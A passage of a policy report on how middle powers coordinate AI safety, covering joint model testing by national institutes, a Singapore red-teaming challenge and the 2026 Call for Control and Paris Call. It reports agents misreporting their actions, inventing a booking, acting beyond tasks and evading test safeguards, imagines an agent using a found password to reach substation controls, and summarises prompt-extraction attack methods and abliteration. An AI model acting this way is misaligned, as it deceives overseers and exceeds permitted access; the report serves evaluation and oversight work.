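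South Korea looks like an exception among summit hosts, because hosting does not seem to have led Britain, France or India to regulate AI developers. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. France has no binding rules on these models apart from the EU's, and India has one binding instrument, which applies to online intermediaries. Brazil has hosted none of the AI summits but has 18 binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU. These numbers are too small to prove that hosting has no effect, and they don't measure the quality of the provisions.

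The link between summits and safety institutes is closer. Canada and South Korea were among the governments that planned at Seoul to link their safety institutes, according to the text published by the Australian government. Canada had announced funding for its institute a month before, and South Korea announced plans for one at the summit. Both institutes opened that November. A government needed an institute to join the network, so the summit gave ministers a reason to open one by a certain date. Creating an institute also cost little and put no duty on any company, which may be why many more governments did so than passed a law like South Korea's.

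## Joint model testing by national safety institutes

The safety institutes that Canada and South Korea opened in November 2024 belong to a group of ten government bodies that test AI models together. Supporters of middle powers as conveners expect such work to continue while political leaders disagree, and so far it has. The group has kept meeting since the United States turned against international agreements on AI safety, but it has dropped "safety" from its name, and the United States did not take part in the two joint testing exercises published in 2025.

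### The Network and its new name

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on the statement of intent from the Seoul summit. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The founders described their institutes as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm.

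After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. Trade journalists focused on the dropped word, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British announcement uses "safety" only in the old name and connects the Network's work with public trust and the adoption of AI. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from their own institutes' names. The new name may also have made membership easier to defend in Washington,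 though this is not part of the official explanation.

The United States is still a member. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and hosted the San Diego meeting. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American officials say they take part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States contributes mostly to methods. For example, other members have used CAISI's version of a hacking benchmark and drew heavily on NIST's draft guidance when writing their own.

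### How a joint test works

The Network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, was about AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how nine members carried it out. The main part had five steps:

1. The members chose a shared question. They asked how safely agents behave and how well other AI models can judge that behaviour, and limited the tests to fraud and leaks of sensitive information.
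2. They agreed on tasks and scoring. Most tasks came from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. For each type of task, the members defined what counted as a pass or a fail.
3. They translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean. Native speakers checked the results.
4. Singapore ran two models as agents on every task, then used two other models as judges. France and South Korea ran variations with different models and settings.
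5. People at each institute read what the agents had done in their languages and gave their own verdicts. They compared these with the judges' verdicts and discussed borderline cases.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but the agent would come across a hidden malicious instruction while carrying them out, perhaps in a file it had to read. A third group only required the agent to be careful, such as a task to post some tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

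Translation caused more trouble than the members had expected. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent would look less capable than it was. People also disagreed about what was safe, such as whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without first removing the patient's name.

### Results of the 2025 exercises

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second joint testing exercise, in which nine members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The models only had to answer in conversation, and pass rates in some categories reached about 99%.

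The agents in the third exercise did much worse. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Even the agents' best score was below the lowest category score in the conversational tests, though those tests used different models and tasks. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but only with the larger model.

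These pass rates reflect both safety and competence. An agent could fail by helping a fraudster, by refusing a harmless request, or by being unable to finish one. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so treating the pass rate as a measure of safety alone would overstate the danger the test found.

The judge models were not reliable enough to replace people. One disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. The judges classified one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

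Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the EU's role. They gave two open models 119 puzzles, repeated each one ten times, then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, while changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. One model reached its text limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit barely helped. Increasing the attempts per puzzle from five to ten reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

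Seah and colleagues say they were more interested in testing methods than in the models' scores. By that standard the hacking tests succeeded, because a small institute now has some basis for stopping at five attempts and halving the cost.

### Singapore and South Korea's test of data leaks

During the third exercise, the testers saw agents mishandle sensitive information even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea decided to study this together, and published a first round of testing in January 2026 and a fuller one in June. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) covers the June round, for which each institute designed six office or customer-service scenarios.

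| Designed by | Routine task | Information the agent had to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Prepare two new employees using their predecessors' files | Passwords, health details and an access key |
| Singapore | Prepare new employees under a data-sharing policy | Salaries, payroll files and unneeded personal data |
| Singapore | Arrange a follow-up meeting with another company | Internal notes about suing that company |
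| Singapore | Update a customer on a delayed laptop | Suppliers' names and prices |
| Singapore | Handle a refund request | Internal risk flags on the customer |
| Singapore | Solve a technical problem using old support tickets | Private access tokens |
| South Korea | Report on security weaknesses | Network details and credentials |
| South Korea | Move software settings to a public repository | Keys, tokens and server addresses |
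| South Korea | Pass a VIP customer's request to two partners | Details that each partner may not see |
| South Korea | Book flights and add them to a calendar | Passport, card and booking details |
| South Korea | Publish a progress report on a software project | Tokens, server details and users' data |
| South Korea | Write public help articles from internal records | Customers' data and internal notes |

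Both institutes tested the same three models, two closed and one open, and withheld their names. Each built its own testing environment and ran every scenario ten times with every model, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the human user and also graded the results. It answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task, some about whether the agent had done the job correctly and others about whether it had protected the data. If the agent never sent an email, the grader marked questions about leaks in that email "not applicable", so an agent could not earn a good safety score by doing nothing.

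The next table has the share of runs in which an agent met every condition, for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios and tester | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, tested by Singapore | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore's scenarios, tested by South Korea | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's scenarios, tested by Singapore | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
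| South Korea's scenarios, tested by South Korea | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

Most failures were narrow. Across each set of scenarios, the models met at least 74% of the correctness conditions and 80% of the safety conditions, but a single mistake made a run fail. The agents usually recognised obvious secrets such as passwords. They did worse when the user was pushy or when the same fact was safe to tell one person but not another. In all of Singapore's runs of the laptop scenario, where the customer kept asking about suppliers, models A and C did the job correctly but failed at least one safety condition.

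Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One agent handling a refund reasoned that it must not reveal the customer's risk flags, revealed them to the customer, and then reported that it had not. Another reported a payment confirmation that never appeared and added the unconfirmed flights to the user's calendar. A company that checked only the agent's final message would have missed both failures.

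The two institutes' totals differ by no more than five percentage points in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, model B on Singapore's scenarios, they differ by 23 points. Both institutes found that model B protected the data in nearly every run, so they disagreed about how often it had finished the job correctly. Baek and colleagues take the variation as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce a result with independently built environments. If only one institute had run the tests, readers could not have known how much the result depended on its software.

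The gap had been wider in the first round. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model met every condition in 39% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of South Korea's. The models and scenarios changed between the rounds, so better methods may not explain all of the improvement. Human checkers also disagreed with the grader less often over time, on 18% of the safety questions they reviewed in January and fewer than 5% in June.

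### The 2026 red-teaming challenge

Singapore also works with countries outside the Network. From 19 to 21 January 2026, its digital regulator IMDA brought together more than 80 experts from 14 Asian countries to test AI applications by attacking them. China took part through Concordia AI, which later helped run the second Singapore Consensus meeting. The Network only observed, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists the French and South Korean institutes among the observers.

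IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven simulated applications that ran on two open models, one from Google and one from AI Singapore. Participants had three hours to make the applications reveal hidden text, and they spent half that time working in English and half in a language of their own country. Everyone succeeded at least once in each language, but only six people succeeded with all seven applications in both.

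IMDA concluded that most kinds of attack worked better in the regional languages. Its figures strongly support this only for attacks that disguised forbidden words by misspelling or encoding them, which succeeded in 53% of attempts in regional languages and 22% in English. Attacks that exploited a model's weaker understanding of a language also worked better in the regional languages, at 59% against 48%. Hiding the request inside a technical task worked equally well in both, while appeals to politeness or authority worked better in English, at 38% against 26%.

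At least one of the applications was deliberately easy to attack, because its instructions stated that security was not a concern and that it could completely trust the user. The success rates therefore reveal little about commercial products. The comparison between languages is more useful to a company that has tested its chatbot in English and plans to sell it in Cambodia. IMDA advises developers to repeat each attack many times, check answers before users see them, and have native speakers test each language.

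In an earlier, larger challenge in late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for a different problem, biased stereotypes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presents the challenge as support for the Network's testing work.

### Everyday failures and severe risks

Most of the joint exercises described here tested for everyday failures. The hacking puzzles come closest to the dangers that governments named at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. None of the exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could itself escape human control.

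The Singaporean and South Korean institutes started with ordinary tasks because, they argue, researchers have concentrated on deliberate attacks and paid less attention to leaks in routine use, even as companies give agents access to email and databases. The Network's members devoted their first guidance to automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first.

Severe risks are also harder to test jointly, because the test material is more dangerous for ten governments to share than a scenario about a late laptop. Questions that test whether a model knows how to make a weapon would also help somebody who wanted to make one. Canada's institute recommends openness about methods in general but would withhold sensitive material on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open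 questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Still, some of the skills carry over to testing for severe risks. In the flight-booking scenario, an agent that could not open the airline site decided that it was in a demonstration and invented a reservation. Studies of severe risks would also be unreliable if a model behaved differently when it suspected a test. To find out whether a more dangerous model was deceiving them, testers would again need to build convincing environments and compare the model's actions with its claims.

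### Access, staff and computing power

The joint exercises mostly tested models that had already been released, so the testers did not need developers to grant them special access. The hacking tests and the red-teaming challenge used open models, and Singapore and South Korea accessed theirs through APIs. But the results came too late to affect the models' release.

Britain's institute had access to Fable 5 before its release, but the June 2026 directive showed that the US government could revoke such access. No government can withdraw an open model that a tester has already downloaded, though the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

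The US government has meanwhile sought more access for itself. NIST signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had completed a framework for testing American models' hacking abilities. The framework is voluntary, but a company that refuses has more reason to worry about how the US government might respond than it would if it refused Kenya or Canada.

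AI companies may become more willing to admit outside evaluators. In September 2026 several of their leaders called for independent evaluators to work inside the companies. More than 100 researchers and others replied in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep editorial control, disclose their methods and findings, and take no payment that depends on the result. They also want each company to admit several evaluating organisations. A government institute could meet these conditions, but they don't oblige an American company to choose a foreign institute. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also raises the question of how to make the results useful once evaluators have access.

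Staff and computing power also limit the work. The third exercise had about 70 listed contributors, many of them needed for languages and annotation, while eight people wrote the Singapore–South Korea report. In the hacking tests, the basic runs alone could have used almost three billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per model. An institute as small as Canada's has to choose its tests carefully. Sharing the work helps. In the hacking exercise, Kenya, Canada and South Korea analysed results from runs that other members had paid for.

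### Effects on standards and decisions

The clearest product of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators. The members completed it in July, when they met in Seoul. They advise evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, avoid benchmarks that every strong model already passes, and check automated grades against human ones. They left out red-teaming, detailed guidance on agents, and studies of whether AI makes people more capable of causing harm. They plan to address agents next.

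The guide is voluntary and grew out of principles that the members had agreed by February, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. American influence on the guide is the easiest to trace. The members name NIST's draft as the most notable work they built on, and NIST said in February that the group's early consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. But the guide also directs evaluators to testing software from Britain and Singapore.

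The exercises have changed what the institutes themselves do. South Korea built its environment for the data-leak tests with Inspect, a program from Britain's institute. The subject of those tests came from a problem the members had noticed in the third exercise, and the two institutes refined their scenarios after the first round. Methods have accumulated across the exercises, as proponents of convening predicted.

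Effects on products are much harder to trace. Because Singapore and South Korea did not name the models, a bank buying an agent cannot tell which two models failed a safety condition in all of Singapore's laptop runs. Anonymity keeps attention on the method and avoids disputes with companies, but it also removes most of the public pressure to fix faults. A developer may have recognised a problem in these reports and corrected it privately.

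France's institute has since advised evaluators with few resources to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Institutes following this advice could run a joint test to help a ministry decide whether to let an AI agent read citizens' tax files, and agree beforehand what rate of leaks would rule it out.

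## The leaders' calls of autumn 2026 for control of frontier AI

Between the Seoul summit of 2024 and September 2026, middle powers jointly asked very little of frontier developers. They worked together mostly on research, voluntary reporting and tests of released models. Then, between 21 September and 30 November 2026, leaders of middle powers called for mandatory testing before release, raised the idea of a UN treaty, and persuaded Anthropic and OpenAI to promise ways of shutting down their models.

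### The incidents of summer 2026 and the Evian meeting

France hosted the G7 summit at Evian in June, the same month the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models. The AI discussions at the summit produced no binding commitments, but five months later the signatories of the Paris Call counted them among the efforts that had laid the groundwork for cooperation.

The incidents that changed the leaders' tone became public after Evian. AsiaOne reports that in July Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had acted on their own, beyond their tasks. Some AI agents tried to hack businesses and governments and occasionally succeeded, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). In September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the pace of development.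 On 16 September OpenAI began a scheme for tracking and disclosing cases of models acting beyond their tasks, and released six reports.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was already calling other leaders. He argued in an interview that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The comparison explains why he took the warnings seriously, but it also shows his difficulty, because the AI companies he was worried about are in California, while the arms makers Norway can regulate are Norwegian.

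### The Call for Control

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The copy on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. They made three demands:

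1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, which should include mandatory testing before release. Qualified independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
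3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

These were the most specific demands that a group of middle-power leaders had jointly made of developers, though they were milder than some reports suggested. The leaders asked only that states "explore" an institution, whereas Garekar described the Call as a demand for binding international oversight by governments. The leaders also put mandatory testing inside protocols that the companies would write, and they named no law that would require the tests. A company can remove a test it imposes on itself, as several did when they revised the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

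An institution cannot respond to a model that crosses a capability threshold until someone has defined that threshold, and the Seoul ministers' plan to define it lapsed.

Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call alongside Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye and eleven European countries. The leaders also wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. That gap was India's main concern in February. This statement may have made the Call easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign. It also weakens the American argument that a focus on safety excludes developing countries.

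The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call as of 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). South Korea had not signed either, so none of the four countries that had hosted an AI summit supported the Call at its launch. The number of signatories grew from 21 countries on 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026) to about 30 by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

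### Singapore's idea of a framework convention

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common international legal framework in his speech there, but neither man presented a draft.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later agreements. In the best-known example, the UN's climate convention, governments agreed on aims and institutions in 1992 and added emission targets for richer countries at Kyoto in 1997. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the Kyoto targets. A reluctant power can therefore join the general treaty without accepting the burdensome limits that follow. The ozone treaties went better,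 since governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and limits on specific chemicals two years later. But relatively few companies made those chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Even two years would be slow for AI, because companies release new frontier models every few months.

Balakrishnan named two existing bodies as examples of what a new institution might do. The International Telecommunication Union sets technical standards for communications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees the peaceful and safe use of nuclear technology. States mostly follow telecommunications standards because equipment that doesn't meet them can't connect to anyone else's. A similar body for AI could probably agree on a common format for test results. But limits on dangerous models would need something closer to the IAEA's inspections, because a state or company could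 gain by secretly breaking the limits. Inspectors can measure uranium, but nobody yet has a reliable way to inspect AI development.

He ruled out a pause because he thought it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He compared safeguards to the brakes on a fast car and to traffic lights that drivers in New York and Beijing understand the same way. He wanted rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

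Rivalry and money also make governments and companies reluctant to accept limits. Balakrishnan answered that good rules let people move faster because they can trust the technology. This is plausible for a bank that hesitates to use an unreliable AI agent, but less persuasive for two laboratories competing to train the next model, since the one that skips a long test finishes first.

### The October meeting and Singapore's reporting pilot

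Norway and Finland hosted a virtual leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety on 28 October. The European Commission and 22 countries took part. They discussed risk management, trust in frontier models and common rules. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for reporting AI incidents across borders.

Wong drew a comparison with aviation. When two aircraft pass too close to each other but land safely, investigators still want to know why it happened, because the same mistakes could kill people the next time. Near misses also happen far more often than crashes, so they give investigators more to learn from. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that develop them. Businesses and governments that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses, but existing rules may not require them to report these.

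Under Wong's proposal, interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. The pilot would show what was practical before anyone designed a wider system. An invented case shows how this might work, though its forms and contact points are assumptions because Wong has only outlined the scheme.

Suppose a power company in Bergen uses an AI agent, built on an American model, to schedule repairs. One night the agent cannot open a file it needs. It finds an engineer's password in an old log, uses it to enter the system that controls the substations, and is about to change a setting when the supervisor notices and stops it. There is no power cut, and no law requires the company to report what happened.

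1. The company fills in a form that the participating countries have agreed on. It selects the category for an agent that used access nobody had given it, and records that there was no harm. It adds the model's version, the tools the agent could use and how the supervisor stopped it, but leaves out the password and the addresses of its systems.
2. A Norwegian agency checks the form and sends it to the other participants over a secure channel.
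3. An official in Singapore finds a similar report from a port operator. The port used different software but the same version of the model. One such event could have been the result of a careless set-up in Bergen. Two suggest that the model itself may tend to look for passwords.
4. The participating governments warn other users to remove passwords from their logs, and their safety institutes write a test for the behaviour. They also send both reports to the developer, which can search its own records for more cases and retrain the model.

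The third step would justify the pilot, but it works only if both countries classify the event the same way. If Norway filed it as a cyberattack and Singapore as a software fault, officials might not connect the two reports. Agreeing on categories is tedious, but it is the part officials can finish without a new treaty or permission from Washington.

The last step is the weakest. After an aircraft near miss, investigators can usually obtain flight data, and a regulator can ground an unsafe type of aircraft. Here the developer holds the most useful records and would have no duty to share them. The power company might also keep quiet if it feared bad publicity or a lawsuit. Keeping its reports confidential would reassure it, but the public would then learn less about which models fail.

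Wong also wanted the group to divide its work among smaller sets of interested countries from different regions, and to use existing schemes instead of duplicating them. Dividing the work would spare 30 governments from agreeing on every detail. Using existing schemes would make the OECD an obvious partner, because Mathias Cormann had proposed in February a common format for incidents and near misses. Unless a named government takes charge of each task, each group may wait for another to begin.

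### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron brought together around 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but that the United States did not sign the resulting declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

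Macron warned of real risks to collective security. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists his priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Safety had been a minor subject at his February 2025 summit. The host and the city were the same, so the change suggests that events since then mattered more than who was convening.

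Six governments signed the Paris declaration on the day. They were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and all except France had also signed the Call for Control at its launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies and four civil society bodies, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. By the next morning, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments. It listed only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI without explanation.

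The companies include model developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, as well as Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video. Amazon and xAI, which both published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, are on neither list.

The signatories committed to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave the Network of safety institutes a role in making test results comparable. They also accepted that everyone who builds or uses AI has some responsibility for it, and that governments and companies need to share warnings quickly.

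The wording was still changing on the day. The Canadian copy calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy also include verification in the same sentence. Verification matters because outsiders can rarely tell from a company's own description whether it has kept a promise. But the signatories did not explain who would verify what.

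### The two texts clause by clause

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories at launch | 20 countries and the European Commission, 21 September | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies, 9 November |
| Later count | About 30 countries, 2 November | Nine governments and nine companies, 10 November |
| Duties of companies | Transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release | Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks, and ways to shut models down |
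| Who tests | Qualified independent evaluators with sufficient access | Qualified independent evaluators, where appropriate and proportionate to the risk |
| What is published | Safety protocols should be transparent, but there is no mention of publishing test results | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, in a public repository |
| After an incident | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Governments and companies share timely warnings and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
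| Liability for large-scale damage | No mention | Governments recognise that laws need to clarify it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No mention | Governments will offer confidential channels |
| New international institution | UN members should explore one | No mention |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| Budget | None | None |

The Call for Control is firmer about testing than the Paris Call, but only the Paris Call has companies' signatures. Under the Paris Call, developers will support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets two outside groups test its models could keep that promise without changing anything.

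The promise about shutdown is more demanding because it covers models in training and those that a company uses only internally. The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked for tests before release, which could leave out a model that its developer never releases. Yet they had cited systems that got around safeguards during testing, so a model can cause trouble before it is released.

The duty to shut models down also covers only operations within a developer's control, so it does not apply to copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded. Users can remove such a copy's trained refusal of dangerous requests through a technique called abliteration. In the Paris Call, developers "acknowledge" that risk and say it is important to address it while keeping the benefits of open models. They do not say how, and the two aims may conflict.

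One clause, which could become stronger with time, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. The promise has little content where no such standard exists, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already said publicly that they will comply if a government adopts a serious one. The clause's value therefore depends mostly on what the nine governments now do at home. Canada has no binding standard for frontier models, and no British law puts a duty on their developers.

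The plan to publish results would help buyers and smaller safety institutes if companies followed it. But a developer could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive, and the signatories did not name anyone to settle such disputes. They also did not choose an organisation to run the repository, and they listed attack tests, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress-test results only as possible contents.

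Neither text sets a date or assigns money, so both are harder to check than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which had a fixed deadline. A company that has published no findings under the Paris Call by 2028 could still claim to be working on them.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that, after the Paris meeting, Britain planned to take international standards to the G20. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

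Burnham wants nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject, so the Compact has a senior politician responsible for it at home. Neither earlier text clearly has one.

The G20 includes both the United States and China. At least eight of its 19 member countries have supported the Call for Control or the Paris Call, as has the European Commission. Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye signed the Call for Control at its launch, and France, Japan and the United Kingdom had signed the Paris Call by 10 November. Burnham would begin with a group of governments that have already accepted independent evaluation and incident reporting.

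The G20 works by consensus, so if the United States objected to independent checks, Britain would have to weaken the text or publish it without American support. India faced a similar choice in February and produced a declaration that Washington could sign, with almost no safety content. Burnham could aim for a narrower agreement, such as one on how governments warn one another about a dangerous model. That would burden American companies less than testing requirements, and Washington might want to receive such warnings too.

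Britain's domestic position weakens its case. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. Other governments could use the same argument and wait for Britain. Binding British rules would also give the companies that signed in Paris a standard to comply with.

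### Whether the texts can matter without Washington and Beijing

Within a week of the Call for Control, Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, described it as a promise to want to make rules, with no treaty, obligation or sanctions behind it. He thought politicians needed to show that they were acting, even though they knew they had no power over American companies. Morten Goodwin, an AI professor at the University of Agder, argued that a Norwegian prime minister's signature does not influence what an American laboratory develops. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reports both views, along with Støre's concession that international control cannot succeed unless the United States and China take part.

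The Paris Call partly counters Goodwin's argument. Six weeks after he spoke, American laboratories signed the text, which the French president had sponsored, even though their own government did not. Companies do not need the US government's permission to publish test results or build a shutdown system. They may welcome a common format, because answering one set of questions takes less work than answering thirty.

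The companies' signatures are weaker evidence that they will do anything new. OpenAI began disclosing troubling behaviour five days before the Call for Control and almost eight weeks before the Paris Call. Anthropic published a safety framework before any summit required one. The commitments would clearly have had an influence if a signatory gave an evaluator access it had previously refused, or delayed a release because of them.

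Another objection is that safety commitments could put the companies that accept them at a competitive disadvantage. If Anthropic spends two extra months on testing and Google does not, Google may win the customers. American companies will also hesitate to accept restrictions that Chinese rivals avoid. Defenders of the texts can reply that most of the Paris commitments take little work, since sharing a warning about a fault or writing down a model's known risks does not take months. But this reply works only for modest measures. A shared limit on dangerous capabilities could stop a release altogether, and then the absence of Google, Meta and every Chinese developer would matter a great deal.

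The French AI safety organisation CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and it sets no shared risk limits. Washington is hard to blame for that gap, because nine governments and several developers could have agreed on one capability that no released model should have, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The agreement would not have bound Google, but it would have shown what the signatories consider intolerable and given Burnham a number or a test to take to the G20.

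The US government could also make some of the promises hard to keep. The June directive cut off foreign safety institutes along with everyone else, so an American company may support independent evaluation in Paris and later lose the right to give a foreign tester access. A middle power can prepare by arranging tests of open models and obtaining written guarantees of access, but the text signed in Paris provides for neither.

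*KI-ledere møtes for å prate om sikkerhet* (Skipperø, 2026) reports that the heads of several large technology companies, including Amodei, were due to discuss AI safety at the White House on 29 September. The United States and China were also making early attempts to set up their own dialogue. Any rules those talks produced could affect frontier development more directly than anything signed in New York or Paris. But Balakrishnan said that a lasting approach must give all states a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models. Two rival powers might agree on how to avoid a war started by AI but say little about other harms, such as the failure of an AI system in a Nairobi hospital.

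Goodwin separately complained that Europe puts its effort into regulation when it also needs innovation. He supports regulating large technology companies, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities. Evaluation can serve both aims, because a country that trains good testers gains a skill that companies need and can check models it did not build.

### Work begun since September

Norway has followed up most visibly. Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that its government was working on a new AI safety strategy by 12 October. On 2 November the government asked the EU to focus on concrete results. Four days later its digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, told Nordic and Baltic colleagues in Copenhagen that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority when it chairs their digital cooperation in 2027.

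Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) connects Norway's priority with the Call for Control. A regional chair can put the subject on agendas for a year and ask officials for reports between meetings. The same ministers adopted a statement about relying too heavily on a few digital providers. They mentioned closer cooperation in buying cloud services, which could eventually give small countries more leverage when they ask suppliers for safety information. No Nordic or Baltic government has announced that it will make providing this information a condition of purchase.

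Britain and Norway signed a joint statement of intent on 12 November. The ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, with each sharing what it knows about security, testing and the risks of advanced systems. The two countries' national cybersecurity agencies would also contribute. Named departments in London and Oslo will coordinate the work, which makes it easier to follow up than the Paris repository.

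However, testing is only one of six areas in the statement. Others include defence, computing infrastructure and industrial policy, any of which could take up the officials' time. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources. It also refers to a strategic partnership from 2024, so the two governments might have cooperated on AI even without the autumn's declarations.

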